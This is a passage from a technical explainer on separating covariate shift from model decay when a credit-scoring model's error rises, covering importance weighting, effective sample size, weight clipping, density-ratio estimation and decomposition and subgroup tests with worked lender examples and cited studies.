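| Error model predicts 14% for everyone, all weights wrongly 1 | 14% | 0 points | 14% |

When neither part is exactly right, the error in the estimate depends on the product of their errors, so moderate mistakes in both may do little harm. Morrison and colleagues show that this also allows valid confidence intervals with many flexible classifiers, provided the lender uses cross-fitting.

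In *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, Chen and Lei (2024) simulated data with 500 inputs and used estimated weights to calculate a statistic whose true value was 0.5. Without a correction, the estimates were about 0.1 too low on average, and increasing the sample size eightfold hardly helped. A doubly robust correction reduced the average error to less than 0.01. With only five inputs and 2,000 cases, the uncorrected estimate was off by 0.011, so a lender with a short application form has less to gain from the extra model.

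### Counting the same change twice

A lender that has already applied segment weights may want to multiply them by the domain classifier's weights. Wang does this, using the segment weights for changes between segments and the classifier for changes within them. The product is correct only if the classifier compares the current data with a reference sample that already has the new segment proportions. Wang specifies such a sample, but a lender could easily train the classifier on the original reference data by mistake.

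In case A, a classifier trained on the original data would already give weights of 0.625 and 2.5. The segment weights are the same, so multiplying the two sets together squares them to 0.39 and 6.25. The reweighted mix would then be 20% salaried and 80% self-employed, with an error rate of 26%. Since the current error rate is 20%, the model would seem to have improved by six points even though it has not changed.

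The simplest solution is to include the segment among the classifier's inputs and use only the classifier's weights. A lender that prefers to keep both sets of weights should apply the segment weights while training the classifier and use the weighted number of reference cases in the sample-size correction.

### Results for two simulated portfolios

The two portfolios on which Wang tested the domain classifier also show what its weights do to KS.

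| | Rising share of a high-risk group | Weaker separation, same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference KS | 51.3% | 74.6% |
| Current KS | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Reweighted reference KS | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| Gap as a share of the reweighted KS | +4% | −64% |

For the portfolio with the growing high-risk group, the gap that remains after reweighting no longer exceeds the 20% threshold, so the diagnosis stops there. For the other portfolio, reweighting explains none of the fall, and Wang treats the remaining gap as evidence of a problem with the model.

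Unlike case C, neither simulation combines a change in mix with decay. Wang also reports one result for each simulation rather than the spread over repeated simulations. The segment weights had no effect on KS in either portfolio, so the results do not test multiplying the two sets of weights.

### Forecasting before the outcomes arrive

Until current labels arrive, the reweighted error is only a forecast that assumes the conditional errors have not changed. In case A the forecast is 20%, which is correct. The forecast is too low in the other two cases. It is 14% in case B, where the actual error turns out to be 20%, and 20% in case C, where the actual error turns out to be 24%. A larger sample of applications would not help, because the applications contain no information about a change in P(Y | X).

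Morrison and colleagues applied their methods to a lung cancer diagnosis model built with data from a large screening trial. They wanted to know how well it would perform among everyone eligible for screening in the United States. A national health survey recorded these people's characteristics but not the outcomes needed to evaluate the model.

Leest and colleagues measured how wrong such forecasts can be. Their model predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They forecast its F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of departures it catches. They simulated a real decline in listening, and then a failed database join that set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. The table gives the average error of each forecast.

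| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Weighting was almost exact when users really did listen less, but after the failed join it was worse than making no adjustment. In the reference data, users with no recorded activity were inactive and often left. In the faulty data, many users with a zero were still listening, so the fault had changed P(Y | X) for the recorded inputs. Optimal transport pairs each current user with a labelled reference user and assumes that the recorded inputs changed but the outcomes did not. This assumption suits a database fault but not a real change in behaviour.

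If the lender knows about a fault, it can reproduce the fault in the reference inputs, run the model on them again, and calculate the weights from unaffected variables. Leest and colleagues tried this on loans from the lending platform LendingClub, after making some of the inputs unavailable. Forecasts of accuracy that assumed no change were wrong by 6.7 percentage points on average. Ordinary weighting reduced the error to 1.8 points, and combining it with reproducing the fault reduced it to 1.5. For the F1-score, however, assuming no change gave the smallest error (0.029, against 0.035 for weighting and 0.034 for the combined method). The lender should therefore test the forecast on the measure it intends to use.

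In a twelve-week simulation with the streaming data, even the combined method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall came as the share of users leaving almost doubled, and the faults the researchers had added did not cause it. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a team relying on the forecast would have learned of the problem more than five weeks late.

The lender can also forecast the error by averaging the chances of a mistake implied by the model's own probabilities. This needs no weights, but it fails if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose they imply a 20% chance of a mistake for each self-employed applicant, when the true figure is 30%. In case A, averaging would forecast an error of 15%, while weighting would forecast 20% because it uses the errors the model actually made. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen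 and colleagues, 2025) compared the simple average with more complex methods on artificial data. The average was often the most accurate, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) offers another method designed for covariate shift, for models with two possible outcomes.

### The performance expected from a correct model

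Instead of weighting old outcomes, medical researchers often use the model-based c-statistic, the benchmark mentioned earlier for the IMASH trial, which van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues introduced in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*. It treats the model's predicted risks as correct. For patients i and j with predicted risks p_i and p_j,

expected AUC = [ sum of p_i × (1 − p_j) over ordered pairs with p_i > p_j ] / [ sum of p_i × (1 − p_j) over all ordered pairs ],

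with ties counting as half in the numerator. Each term is the probability that patient i has the outcome and patient j does not. Researchers can also draw artificial outcomes from the predicted risks many times and average the resulting AUCs.

For the lender whose applicants have correct predicted risks of 10% and 30%, this gives 0.633 on the old mix and 0.656 on the new one, the same as weighting. The two methods differ when the predicted risks are wrong, because only weighting uses the observed outcomes. The model-based figure does not require overlap, so the lender could calculate it for a new segment, but the result would then depend entirely on the model's predictions for applicants it had never seen. To estimate the effect of the mix, the lender should compare the model-based figures from the two periods. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative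 ability in patient clusters* also describes a version that first adjusts the predictions to the new outcomes and so reflects errors in the model.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested the benchmark in simulations with one input.

| New patients | Original AUC | New AUC | Expected AUC if the model were correct |
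|---|---|---|---|
| More alike, input equally predictive | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| More varied, input less predictive | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The AUC fell when the new patients were more alike, although the model was still right. When they were more varied, the AUC should have risen to 0.96, but a weaker relationship between input and outcome cancelled out the gain. A test based only on the change in AUC raised an alarm in 18% to 39% of the simulations where the model was still right, depending on the sample size, but in at most 3% of those where it had become worse.

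Nieboer and colleagues also developed a model to predict death within six months of a traumatic brain injury and tested it on 14 other studies. Its original AUC was 0.71. In the SLIN study it was 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected for that mix of patients, so the mix explains most of the fall. In the HIT I study the model did worse than expected even though its AUC rose to 0.72, because the expected AUC was 0.77.

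The researchers attribute the results of eight studies, including HIT I, largely to incorrect coefficients in the model. But in five of the eight, the AUC was higher than expected, by as much as 0.12 in the APOE study. If those differences are not due to chance, the model's inputs were more closely related to death in these studies than in the original data, and P(Y | X) changed in a way that made the model rank patients better.

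## Checking whether the weights can be trusted

Reweighting can only reuse cases that the lender already has. If applicants like the current ones were rare in the reference period, the reweighted error depends mostly on a handful of old loans. If there were no such applicants, reweighting cannot show how the model would have handled them. The lender should check for both problems before interpreting the reweighted error.

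### Rare and missing reference cases

Suppose another lender has 2,000 reference loans, only ten of which went to delivery drivers, but drivers now make up 20% of its borrowers. Each driver's loan gets a weight of 20% / 0.5% = 40, and every other loan gets a weight of about 0.8. If the model misclassified three of the ten drivers' loans and 10% of the rest, the reweighted error is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. One more mistake among the drivers' loans would raise it by two percentage points. The reweighted error has a standard error of about three percentage points, compared with less than one for an ordinary average of 2,000 loans.

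If the reference data contained only one driver, the weight would be 400, and the result would depend on whether the model classified that borrower correctly. Suppose the model's true error rate for drivers is 30%. The correct figure for the reweighted error is then 14%, but the estimate has a 70% chance of being about 8% and a 30% chance of being about 28%. The bootstrap would not reveal this problem, because if the model classified the only driver correctly, no bootstrap sample can contain a misclassified driver.

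*Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) reports the same lopsided pattern in a simulation. The reference inputs came from a narrower normal distribution than the current ones (standard deviation 0.75 instead of 1). Kouw and Loog drew 10,000 reference samples of each size and calculated the weighted loss of one fixed classifier on each sample. The result was too low for most samples and much too high for a minority. With two cases per sample, about twice as many results fell below the average as above it, and the imbalance faded as the samples grew. The pattern reverses when the reference distribution is the wider one. A lender with a narrow reference sample will therefore usually get a reweighted error that is too low, which makes an intact model look decayed.

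If the reference data contain no drivers, the weight for a driver does not exist. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers fields from chemistry to climate science, separates this case from thin overlap, where the weights exist but can be very large. With no drivers, the calculation would still give an error of 10%, the figure for everyone else, with no sign that it had left out a fifth of the current borrowers. The reference data can support only a range. The model's error on drivers must lie between 0% and 100%, so the overall error lies between 8% and 28%. The survey describes methods that narrow such ranges by assuming that average outcomes change only gradually between similar inputs.

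The average weight can reveal a problem, because correct weights average 1 over the reference distribution, as *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* points out. If a fifth of the current cases have no counterpart in the reference data, the average falls to 0.8. Dividing the weights by their sum hides this drop, so the lender should record the average first.

### Effective sample size

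The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In case A, the invented lender has 8,000 reference loans, 6,400 with a weight of 0.625 and 1,600 with a weight of 2.5. The weights add up to 8,000 and their squares add up to 12,500. The effective sample size is therefore 8,000² / 12,500 = 5,120, or 64% of the reference sample. For the lender with ten drivers, the effective sample size is about 231, or 12%.

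*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) repeats Art Owen's derivation of the effective sample size formula. If the weights are fixed and every case's loss has the same variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)². An ordinary average of n cases has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

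As the reference sample grows, the effective share approaches exp(−D₂). D₂ is the order-2 Rényi divergence, which measures how far the current distribution lies from the reference one and equals the logarithm of the average weight among current inputs. In case A, half the current applicants have a weight of 0.625 and half have a weight of 2.5, so the average is 1.5625 and the share approaches 1 / 1.5625, or 64%. If the two distributions are identical, every weight is 1, D₂ is zero and the share is 100%.

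Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that adding an input can never raise this limit. An extra input splits cases that shared one weight into groups whose weights may differ but still average to the original weight, so the sum of squared weights either increases or stays the same.

The formula is only an approximation, and Elvira and colleagues list several faults. It ignores the loss, so it can't show when the same weights may work well for one performance measure and badly for another. In the example with ten drivers, the reweighted error is only about as precise as an average over 140 current loans, because the drivers' results vary more than other people's. Elvira and colleagues propose a variant that, for an error rate, amounts to applying the formula to the misclassified cases alone. The model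 misclassified 202 of the 2,000 loans, and under this variant they count as about 16.

The formula also doesn't account for similarity between cases, so four nearly identical loans to one borrower count as four. Its result can't fall below 1, so even a worthless estimate appears to be based on one good case.

### What the domain AUC implies for the weights

Suppose an input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both periods, and its mean rises from 0 to d. The difference between a random current value and a random reference value then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the best possible domain AUC is Φ(d/√2). A case with value x has weight exp(dx − d²/2). The average squared weight over the reference distribution is exp(d²), so the effective share is exp(−d²).

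With several independent inputs, the effective shares multiply. If each of ten inputs has moved by 0.5, the combined share is 0.78 to the tenth power, or 8%.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Domain AUC | Effective share | Effective size of 10,000 reference cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, 0.5 | 0.64 | 78% | 7,800 |
| One input, 1 | 0.76 | 37% | 3,700 |
| Ten inputs, 0.5 each | 0.87 | 8% | 820 |
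| One input, 2 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 180 |

Importance weighting becomes less reliable as the shift becomes easier to detect. A domain AUC of 0.92 leaves no doubt that the inputs have changed, but after weighting, the lender has the equivalent of only 180 cases for estimating how the change affected its error rate.

With many inputs, the requirement soon becomes impossible to meet. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions an accurate weighted estimate needs roughly exp(L) cases, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight among current inputs. For the normal distributions above, L is d²/2. If each of 100 independent inputs has moved by half a standard deviation, L is 12.5 and the lender needs about 270,000 reference cases. In a much smaller sample, the average of the true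 weights will probably be well below 1, which is another reason to record it. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the observed variance to judge whether the sample is large enough, because a sample that contains none of the rare, heavily weighted cases will look stable.

The weights can be unusable even when the domain AUC is low. For the lender with ten drivers, the best possible domain AUC is only 0.60, too low to trigger NannyML's default alarm, but the effective share is 12%. A change in spread can do even more damage. If an input keeps the same average but its standard deviation grows by 43%, the best possible domain AUC is 0.61, but the weights have infinite variance and the effective share tends to zero as the sample grows. In a sample of 1,000 reference cases, the formula would still typically give a share of about 70%. Elvira and colleagues regard its failure to detect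 infinite variance as a major defect.

### Checking the estimated weights

A high effective share can also mean that the domain classifier has missed the shift. The table shows the three classifiers from the discussion of calibration, all of which have a domain AUC of 0.65 in case A.

| Domain classifier | Average weight | Effective share | Self-employed share after weighting | Reweighted reference error |
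|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1.00 | 64% | 50% | 20% |
| Overconfident | 2.00 | 25% | 90% | 28% |
| Underconfident | 0.90 | 97% | 27% | 15.4% |

The underconfident classifier has the best effective share, but its reweighted error is too low. Its average weight is somewhat suspicious. Comparing the mix of applicants shows the fault clearly, because half of the current applicants are self-employed, so half of the weighted reference data should be too.

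In this balance check, the lender compares each input's weighted average in the reference data with its plain average in the current data. An imbalance matters more when the model's error differs more between groups. If the weighted self-employed share were 45% instead of 50%, the reweighted error would be off by one point, which is 5% of the 20-point difference in error between the groups.

The average of each input can match even when combinations of inputs do not, as in the earlier example of income and employment type. To check for this, the lender can compare averages within groups. It can also train a second domain classifier to tell the weighted reference data from the current data. If the weights are right, the classifier's AUC on held-out cases should be close to 0.5.

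Another quick check is the heaviest case's share of the total weight. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) gives the inverse of this share as an alternative effective sample size. Each of the ten drivers' loans carries 2% of the weight, so this effective sample size is 50, a much more conservative estimate than 231. If a single driver's loan carried the same combined 20%, it would be 5.

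*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights, which for 8,000 cases means the top 268. The curve's shape parameter k shows how quickly very large weights become rare. Below 0.5, the weights have finite variance. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the estimates are often still usable, and above 0.7 the method issues a warning. In the example where the standard deviation grew by 43%, k is 0.51, so reweighting may still work despite the infinite variance. If the standard deviation grew by 83%, k would reach 0.7, but the best achievable domain AUC would still be only 0.68.

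These checks use only the weights of reference cases, so they can miss current cases that have no counterpart in the reference data. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests comparing histograms of the estimated log ratio for the two samples. If the histograms don't overlap, the two distributions cover mostly different cases. The lender can make the same comparison with its domain classifier's scores. The reweighted error cannot measure the model's performance on current applicants who score higher than almost every reference applicant.

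### Clipping and smoothing large weights

The most common remedy for extreme weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. This makes the estimate steadier but biased. If the lender with ten drivers caps the weights at 10, the effective sample size rises from 231 to about 1,260 and the standard error falls from three points to about one. But drivers now carry 6% of the weight instead of 20%, so the reweighted error falls from 14% to 11.2%, a bias of 2.8 points that offsets the whole gain in precision.

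Clipping usually biases the estimate towards the model's old performance. If this lender's current error is 14% and its model has not decayed, clipping leaves 2.8 percentage points of that error unexplained, which will look like decay. The lender should repeat the calculation with several caps. If the conclusion changes with the cap, the reference data are too sparse to support a conclusion.

A cap can also depend on the sample size. Vehtari and colleagues discuss a rule by Edward Ionides that sets the cap at √n times the average weight. For 2,000 loans the cap is about 45, which leaves the drivers' weights of 40 unchanged. This rule still lowers the largest weights too much. Vehtari and colleagues' own method reduces the bias by replacing those weights with values from the fitted Pareto curve. Smoothing can't help with the drivers, because their weights are already equal and the problem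 is that there are too few of them.

*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation* avoids clipping by using the fact that correct weights average 1. If a sample contains too many heavily weighted cases, its average weight exceeds 1 and its weighted loss is probably too high as well. The method subtracts a multiple of the excess:

adjusted estimate = average of [ w(x) × loss − β × (w(x) − 1) ]

The researchers estimate β from the relationship between the weights and the weighted losses. They tested the method by using it to choose a classifier setting on 100,000 simulated datasets. In the 10% of datasets with the most variable weights, ordinary weighting led to clearly worse choices and the adjusted version did not. Across all the datasets, there was almost no difference. The adjustment reduces the variance, but the variance still grows without limit as the reference distribution narrows.

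### Using fewer inputs

Extra inputs can only lower the limiting effective share, so the lender can raise it by removing some. If only two of ten shifted inputs relate to the model's errors, weighting on those two raises the share from 8% to 61%. In the earlier example where every applicant switched from paper to telephone, removing the irrelevant application channel restores overlap completely.

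The drawback is that if a removed input does affect the errors, as region does in the earlier example of northern and southern borrowers, a shift in it goes uncorrected. Maia Polo and Vicente add that P(Y | X) may differ between the two periods after inputs are removed, even if it was the same with the full set.

Their experiments show how much a small effective sample can hurt accuracy. They took ten public datasets and added columns of random noise to most of them, so that each had at least 32 inputs. They then split the cases into training and test sets whose inputs differed so much that the effective share was below 1%, and kept the 75 most damaging splits per dataset. On each split they trained decision trees in four ways. The table gives the average test error for four of the ten regression problems, scaled so that unweighted training on all inputs has an error of 1.

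| Dataset | All inputs, true weights | All inputs, estimated weights | Selected inputs, estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Computer activity | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Wine quality | 1.31 | 1.24 | 0.97 |
| Robot arm (puma32H) | 2.24 | 1.45 | 1.77 |

Weighting with the true weights was worse than not weighting in 19 of 20 comparisons, which used ten datasets once each for regression and classification. So the main problem can't have been poor estimation of the weights. With selected inputs and estimated weights, the error was lower than with all inputs and no weights in 15 of the 20. The experiments didn't test selected inputs without weights, so part of that improvement may have come from the selection alone. They also concern training a model, whereas the lender is evaluating one, but the same shortage of cases affects a weighted average of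 errors.

The lender should choose the inputs by their relationship to the model's errors in the reference data, using cases that are left out of the reweighted estimate. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) instead builds the density ratio from low-dimensional projections of the inputs.

### Restricting the comparison to the overlap

When current cases have no counterpart in the reference data, the lender can exclude applicants whose domain scores lie beyond the range of that data and report what share they make up. It has to apply the same restriction to the current error rate. If the lender with no drivers in its reference data compares a reweighted error of 10% for everyone else with a current error of 14% that includes drivers, it can't tell from the four-point gap whether the model has decayed. Cai and colleagues' shared distribution reduces the influence of such cases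 gradually instead of using a cut-off.

If cases are excluded, the result describes only those that remain, and the excluded ones may well be harder. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, trained several kinds of classifier on artificial data and divided the shifted test data by the ratio of test density to training density. The classifiers were strongly biased towards regions where training cases were dense. A lender that excludes 20% of its applicants and finds no decay among the rest still doesn't know how the model performs on the excluded 20%.

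### Other ways to estimate the density ratio

A domain classifier is one way to estimate the weights, but there are others. KLIEP chooses them so that the weighted reference distribution is as close as possible to the current one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and uLSIF minimises the squared error of the estimated ratio. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that such direct methods are fast but can become unstable when the two distributions differ greatly.

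Some methods keep the ratio small by changing its definition. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) divides one density by the average of both, so the result cannot exceed 2. This relative ratio suits the paper's purpose of comparing distributions, but it is not an importance weight. In case A, it would be 0.77 for the salaried and 1.43 for the self-employed. A lender that used these values as weights would get a reweighted error of 16.3% instead of 20%.

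When two distributions are very far apart, a classifier can separate their samples almost perfectly and still estimate the density ratio poorly, because many different ratios would separate them equally well. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this problem the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In one example, they compared a very narrow normal distribution with a wide one, using a classifier of exactly the right form with only one unknown parameter. The estimate was far off even with 10,000 samples, and reducing its error by equal steps took exponentially more data.

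Their solution is to build a chain of intermediate datasets that change gradually from one distribution into the other, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier in the chain learns from intermediate data but then has to score cases from the original distributions, which creates another distribution shift. It proposes a single multi-class classifier instead. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments.

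More recent methods replace the chain with a continuous path. Following the path usually requires many neural network evaluations for each case, but the one-step method of 2026 needs only one. On real tabular data, it was up to 68 times faster than methods that needed 75 evaluations. However, *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) notes that intermediate steps can still require a classifier to score cases unlike those it learned from.

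These methods are unlikely to make an unreliable reweighted error rate usable. Rhodes and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers began to fail at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 20, which for two unit-variance normal distributions corresponds to means more than six standard deviations apart. When the means are only two standard deviations apart, the divergence is 2 and the effective share is already down to 1.8%. The lender would run out of comparable reference cases long before it needed a better estimate of the ratio.

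## Splitting the drop and testing the residual

In case C, the change in mix explained six points of the ten-point rise in the invented lender's error rate and left a residual of four. The two parts of this split always add up to the total change, but the same is true of other splits, and some give very different figures for the same data.

### Two terms, in either order

For any measure that averages a loss over cases,

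current error − reference error

= sum over x of [ P_cur(x) − P_ref(x) ] × e_ref(x)

+ sum over x of P_cur(x) × [ e_cur(x) − e_ref(x) ].

The first sum, the covariate part, measures the effect of changing the mix while keeping the old conditional errors. The second, the concept part, measures the effect of changing the conditional errors while keeping the new mix. The concept part equals the residual, so it includes the effect of any fault in the model or pipeline as well as concept shift. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to explain differences in income or health between groups.

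In case C, the covariate part is −0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 6 points. The concept part is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. But the lender could equally change the conditional errors first, on the old mix, and then change the mix:

| Order | Covariate part | Concept part |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 6 points | 4 points |
| Conditional errors first | 8.4 points | 1.6 points |

The two orders differ in where they assign 2.4 points of the rise in the overall error rate. The share of self-employed borrowers rose by 30 points and their error rate by eight points, so 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points of the overall rise required both changes. These points go to the concept part if the mix is changed first and to the covariate part if the errors are changed first. In cases A and B only one factor changed, so both orders give the same answer.

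Both orders are valid. Changing the mix first measures how much the decay lowers performance on the lender's current applicants, which is usually what the lender needs to know to decide on a repair. Changing the errors first measures how much the decay would have lowered performance if the old mix had continued. Averaging the two orders gives 7.2 and 2.8 points. The lender should choose the order before it sees the results, since otherwise it could pick whichever one attributes less of the drop to the model.

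The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the mix moved to 90/10 and the error rate in each group rose by two points, the covariate part would be −2, the concept part +2, and the overall error rate would stay at 14%. So it is better to report the parts in points than as percentages of the drop.

The number of current labels usually limits how precisely the concept part can be estimated. With 8,000 reference loans, the 95% interval for the four points in case C runs from about 1.9 to 6.1 if there are 2,000 current loans, and from about 0.3 to 7.7 if there are only 500. These figures assume that employment type is the only input. Feng and colleagues warn that with many inputs and flexible models, inserting the estimated weights or errors directly into the formula does not generally give valid intervals. They correct the estimates much as the doubly robust method described earlier does.

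Feng and colleagues further divide the covariate part. For a hospital, they first replace the old distribution of baseline variables, such as patients' demographics, with the new one. They then replace the distribution of diagnoses among patients with the same demographics, and finally that of outcomes given both. This can show whether the hospital is seeing different people or recording different diagnoses for similar people, but the result again depends on the order of the replacements.

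### Three terms and a shared distribution

The two-term split needs the old conditional error for every kind of current applicant, including kinds that were rare in the reference period. Cai and colleagues avoid this with a method called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE). It compares the old and new conditional errors on a third, artificial mix of inputs that are reasonably common in both periods:

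s(x) is proportional to P_ref(x) × P_cur(x) / [ P_ref(x) + P_cur(x) ].

In case C, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 for salaried borrowers and 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143 for the self-employed. Dividing each by their sum gives a shared mix of 68% salaried and 32% self-employed. An input that is rare in either period is also rare in the shared mix. If the inputs have not changed, the shared mix is the same as the mix in each period.

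The method then goes from the reference error to the current error in three steps:

| Mix | Conditional errors | Average error in case C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (80/20) | Old | 14.0% | – |
| Shared (68/32) | Old | 16.3% | 2.3 points |
| Shared (68/32) | New | 18.9% | 2.5 points |
| Current (50/50) | New | 24.0% | 5.1 points |

The first change is large if the model was already bad at the kinds of cases both periods share. The second measures how much the conditional errors have changed on those cases. The third is large if the model does badly on cases that are common now but were rare or absent in the reference period.

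To estimate the two middle rows, the lender needs weights that make each sample match the shared mix. For a reference case, the weight is proportional to P_cur(x) / [ P_ref(x) + P_cur(x) ]. If the samples are the same size, this ratio is the domain classifier's probability p(x) that the case is current. For a current case, the weight is 1 − p(x). Both weights lie between 0 and 1, whereas an importance weight can be arbitrarily large.

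The full procedure is:

1. Calculate the average loss in each period, using cases that the deployed model did not train on.
2. Calculate α, the share of the pooled cases that are current.
3. Train a domain classifier on the inputs and obtain p(x) for every case.
4. Give each reference case the weight p / [ (1 − α)p + α(1 − p) ] and each current case the weight (1 − p) / [ (1 − α)p + α(1 − p) ].
5. Calculate the weighted average loss in each sample, dividing by the sum of its weights.
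6. Subtract each of the four averages from the next.

The denominators in step 4 correct for unequal sample sizes. The probabilities still have to be calibrated, as they do for importance weights.

Bounded weights limit the influence of rare cases, such as the lender's ten loans to delivery drivers among 2,000 reference loans. Under importance weighting, each driver's loan counted about 50 times as much as any other loan. With bounded weights, it counts only about twice as much, and drivers make up 1.1% of the shared mix, so a single mistake among the ten loans has little effect.

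The drawback is that decay among rare cases ends up in the third term. Suppose the model's error rate has risen from 30% to 50% for drivers but is still 10% for everyone else. Drivers are now a fifth of borrowers, so the concept part of the two-term split is four points. In the three-term split, the middle term is only 0.2 points and the third is 7.6. A lender that read the third term as pure covariate shift would conclude that the model had barely decayed. The same happens on a smaller scale in case C, where about 1.5 of the 5.1 points in the third term come from the higher error rate among the self-employed.

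Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the first and third terms is somewhat arbitrary. It also depends on how the shared mix is defined, and they give two alternatives. One takes the smaller of the two densities at each input. The other adds the densities and excludes inputs that are much more common in one period than in the other.

| Shared mix proportional to | Shares in case C | First term | Middle term | Third term |
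|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_ref × P_cur / (P_ref + P_cur) | 68/32 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Smaller of P_ref and P_cur | 71/29 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| P_ref + P_cur, without one-sided inputs | 65/35 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The middle term changes least, and the researchers report that their own qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice.

In three experiments that predicted employment from census data, the kind of shift was known, and the matching term was the largest each time. In the experiment where the relationship between inputs and employment differed, the middle term was 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about one point. In the two where the age mix differed, the third term was 17.2 and 5.2 points, and the middle term was within 0.3 points of zero.

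Cai and colleagues recommend the ordinary bootstrap for standard errors. Their proof covers a version that repeatedly draws half the data without replacement, but the two gave similar results in their experiments. They also advise making the domain classifier slightly more flexible than would be best for prediction, because bias in its probabilities does more harm here than noise. The method applies only to averages over cases, so it can't split a fall in AUC, KS or the F1-score.

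### Looking for decay within subgroups

An average can hide the decay the lender is looking for. In case C, the model became eight points worse on the self-employed, but this appears as 4, 2.5 or 1.6 points depending on the method. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If the error rate had also fallen from 10% to 2% among salaried borrowers, the concept part would be zero and the current error 20%, as in case A.

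Singh and colleagues designed a procedure called SHIFT to search for such subgroups. The analyst first chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance τ, the largest increase in error that is acceptable. SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses:

- In no sufficiently large subgroup has the change in mix raised the average error by more than τ, with the old conditional errors held fixed.
- In no sufficiently large subgroup has the change in conditional errors raised the average error by more than τ, on that subgroup's current mix.

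Rejecting the first hypothesis means that covariate shift has harmed some subgroup, and rejecting the second means that concept shift has harmed some subgroup. The harmed subgroups may differ.

The second test looks for the subgroup A with the largest value of

average over current cases of [ e_cur(x) − e_ref(x) − τ ] × (1 if x is in A, otherwise 0).

With a tolerance of five points in case C, the drop for the self-employed is three points too large. They make up half of current borrowers, so the value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. For all borrowers together, the average drop is four points, which gives 4 − 5 = −1. A test of the worst subgroup could therefore raise an alarm even though a test of the average would find nothing unacceptable.

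With many inputs, some subgroup will look worse by chance, so SHIFT splits the data. The analyst uses the first part to fit models of the old and new conditional errors and select the cases where the predicted increase exceeds τ. They then test only this subgroup on the second part. If the subgroup is poorly chosen, the test may miss real harm, but the search can't create a false alarm.

The test also has to allow for mistakes in the models fitted on the first part, which is why Singh and colleagues use a double-debiased estimate. If h(x) is the error model's prediction of the old loss, the estimate takes this form:

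average over current cases of [ loss − h(x) − τ ] × (1 if x is in A)

− average over reference cases of w(x) × [ loss − h(x) ] × (1 if x is in A).

Suppose h wrongly predicts 14% for every borrower in case C. The first line is 0.5 × (38 − 14 − 5) = 9.5 points. The second is 0.2 × 2.5 × (30 − 14) = 8 points. The difference is 1.5 points, which is correct even though the error model is wrong. A correct error model would also give the right difference if the weights were wrong, as with the earlier doubly robust estimate.

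Searching for covariate shift is more complicated because the mix of cases within the subgroup matters. The most suspicious subgroup combines hard cases that have become more common with easy cases that have become rarer. Selecting cases this way can make an input look harmful even if it is unrelated to the loss, so Singh and colleagues remove inputs uncorrelated with the loss before running this test.

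They compared SHIFT with two general tests based on kernels, functions that measure how similar two cases are. The simulated data had ten inputs and 8,000 cases per period, and the shift affected only a subgroup. With the tolerance set to zero, the tests detected the shift at these rates:

| Simulated change | SHIFT | Kernel conditional independence test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
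| Concept shift | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Covariate shift | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.46 |

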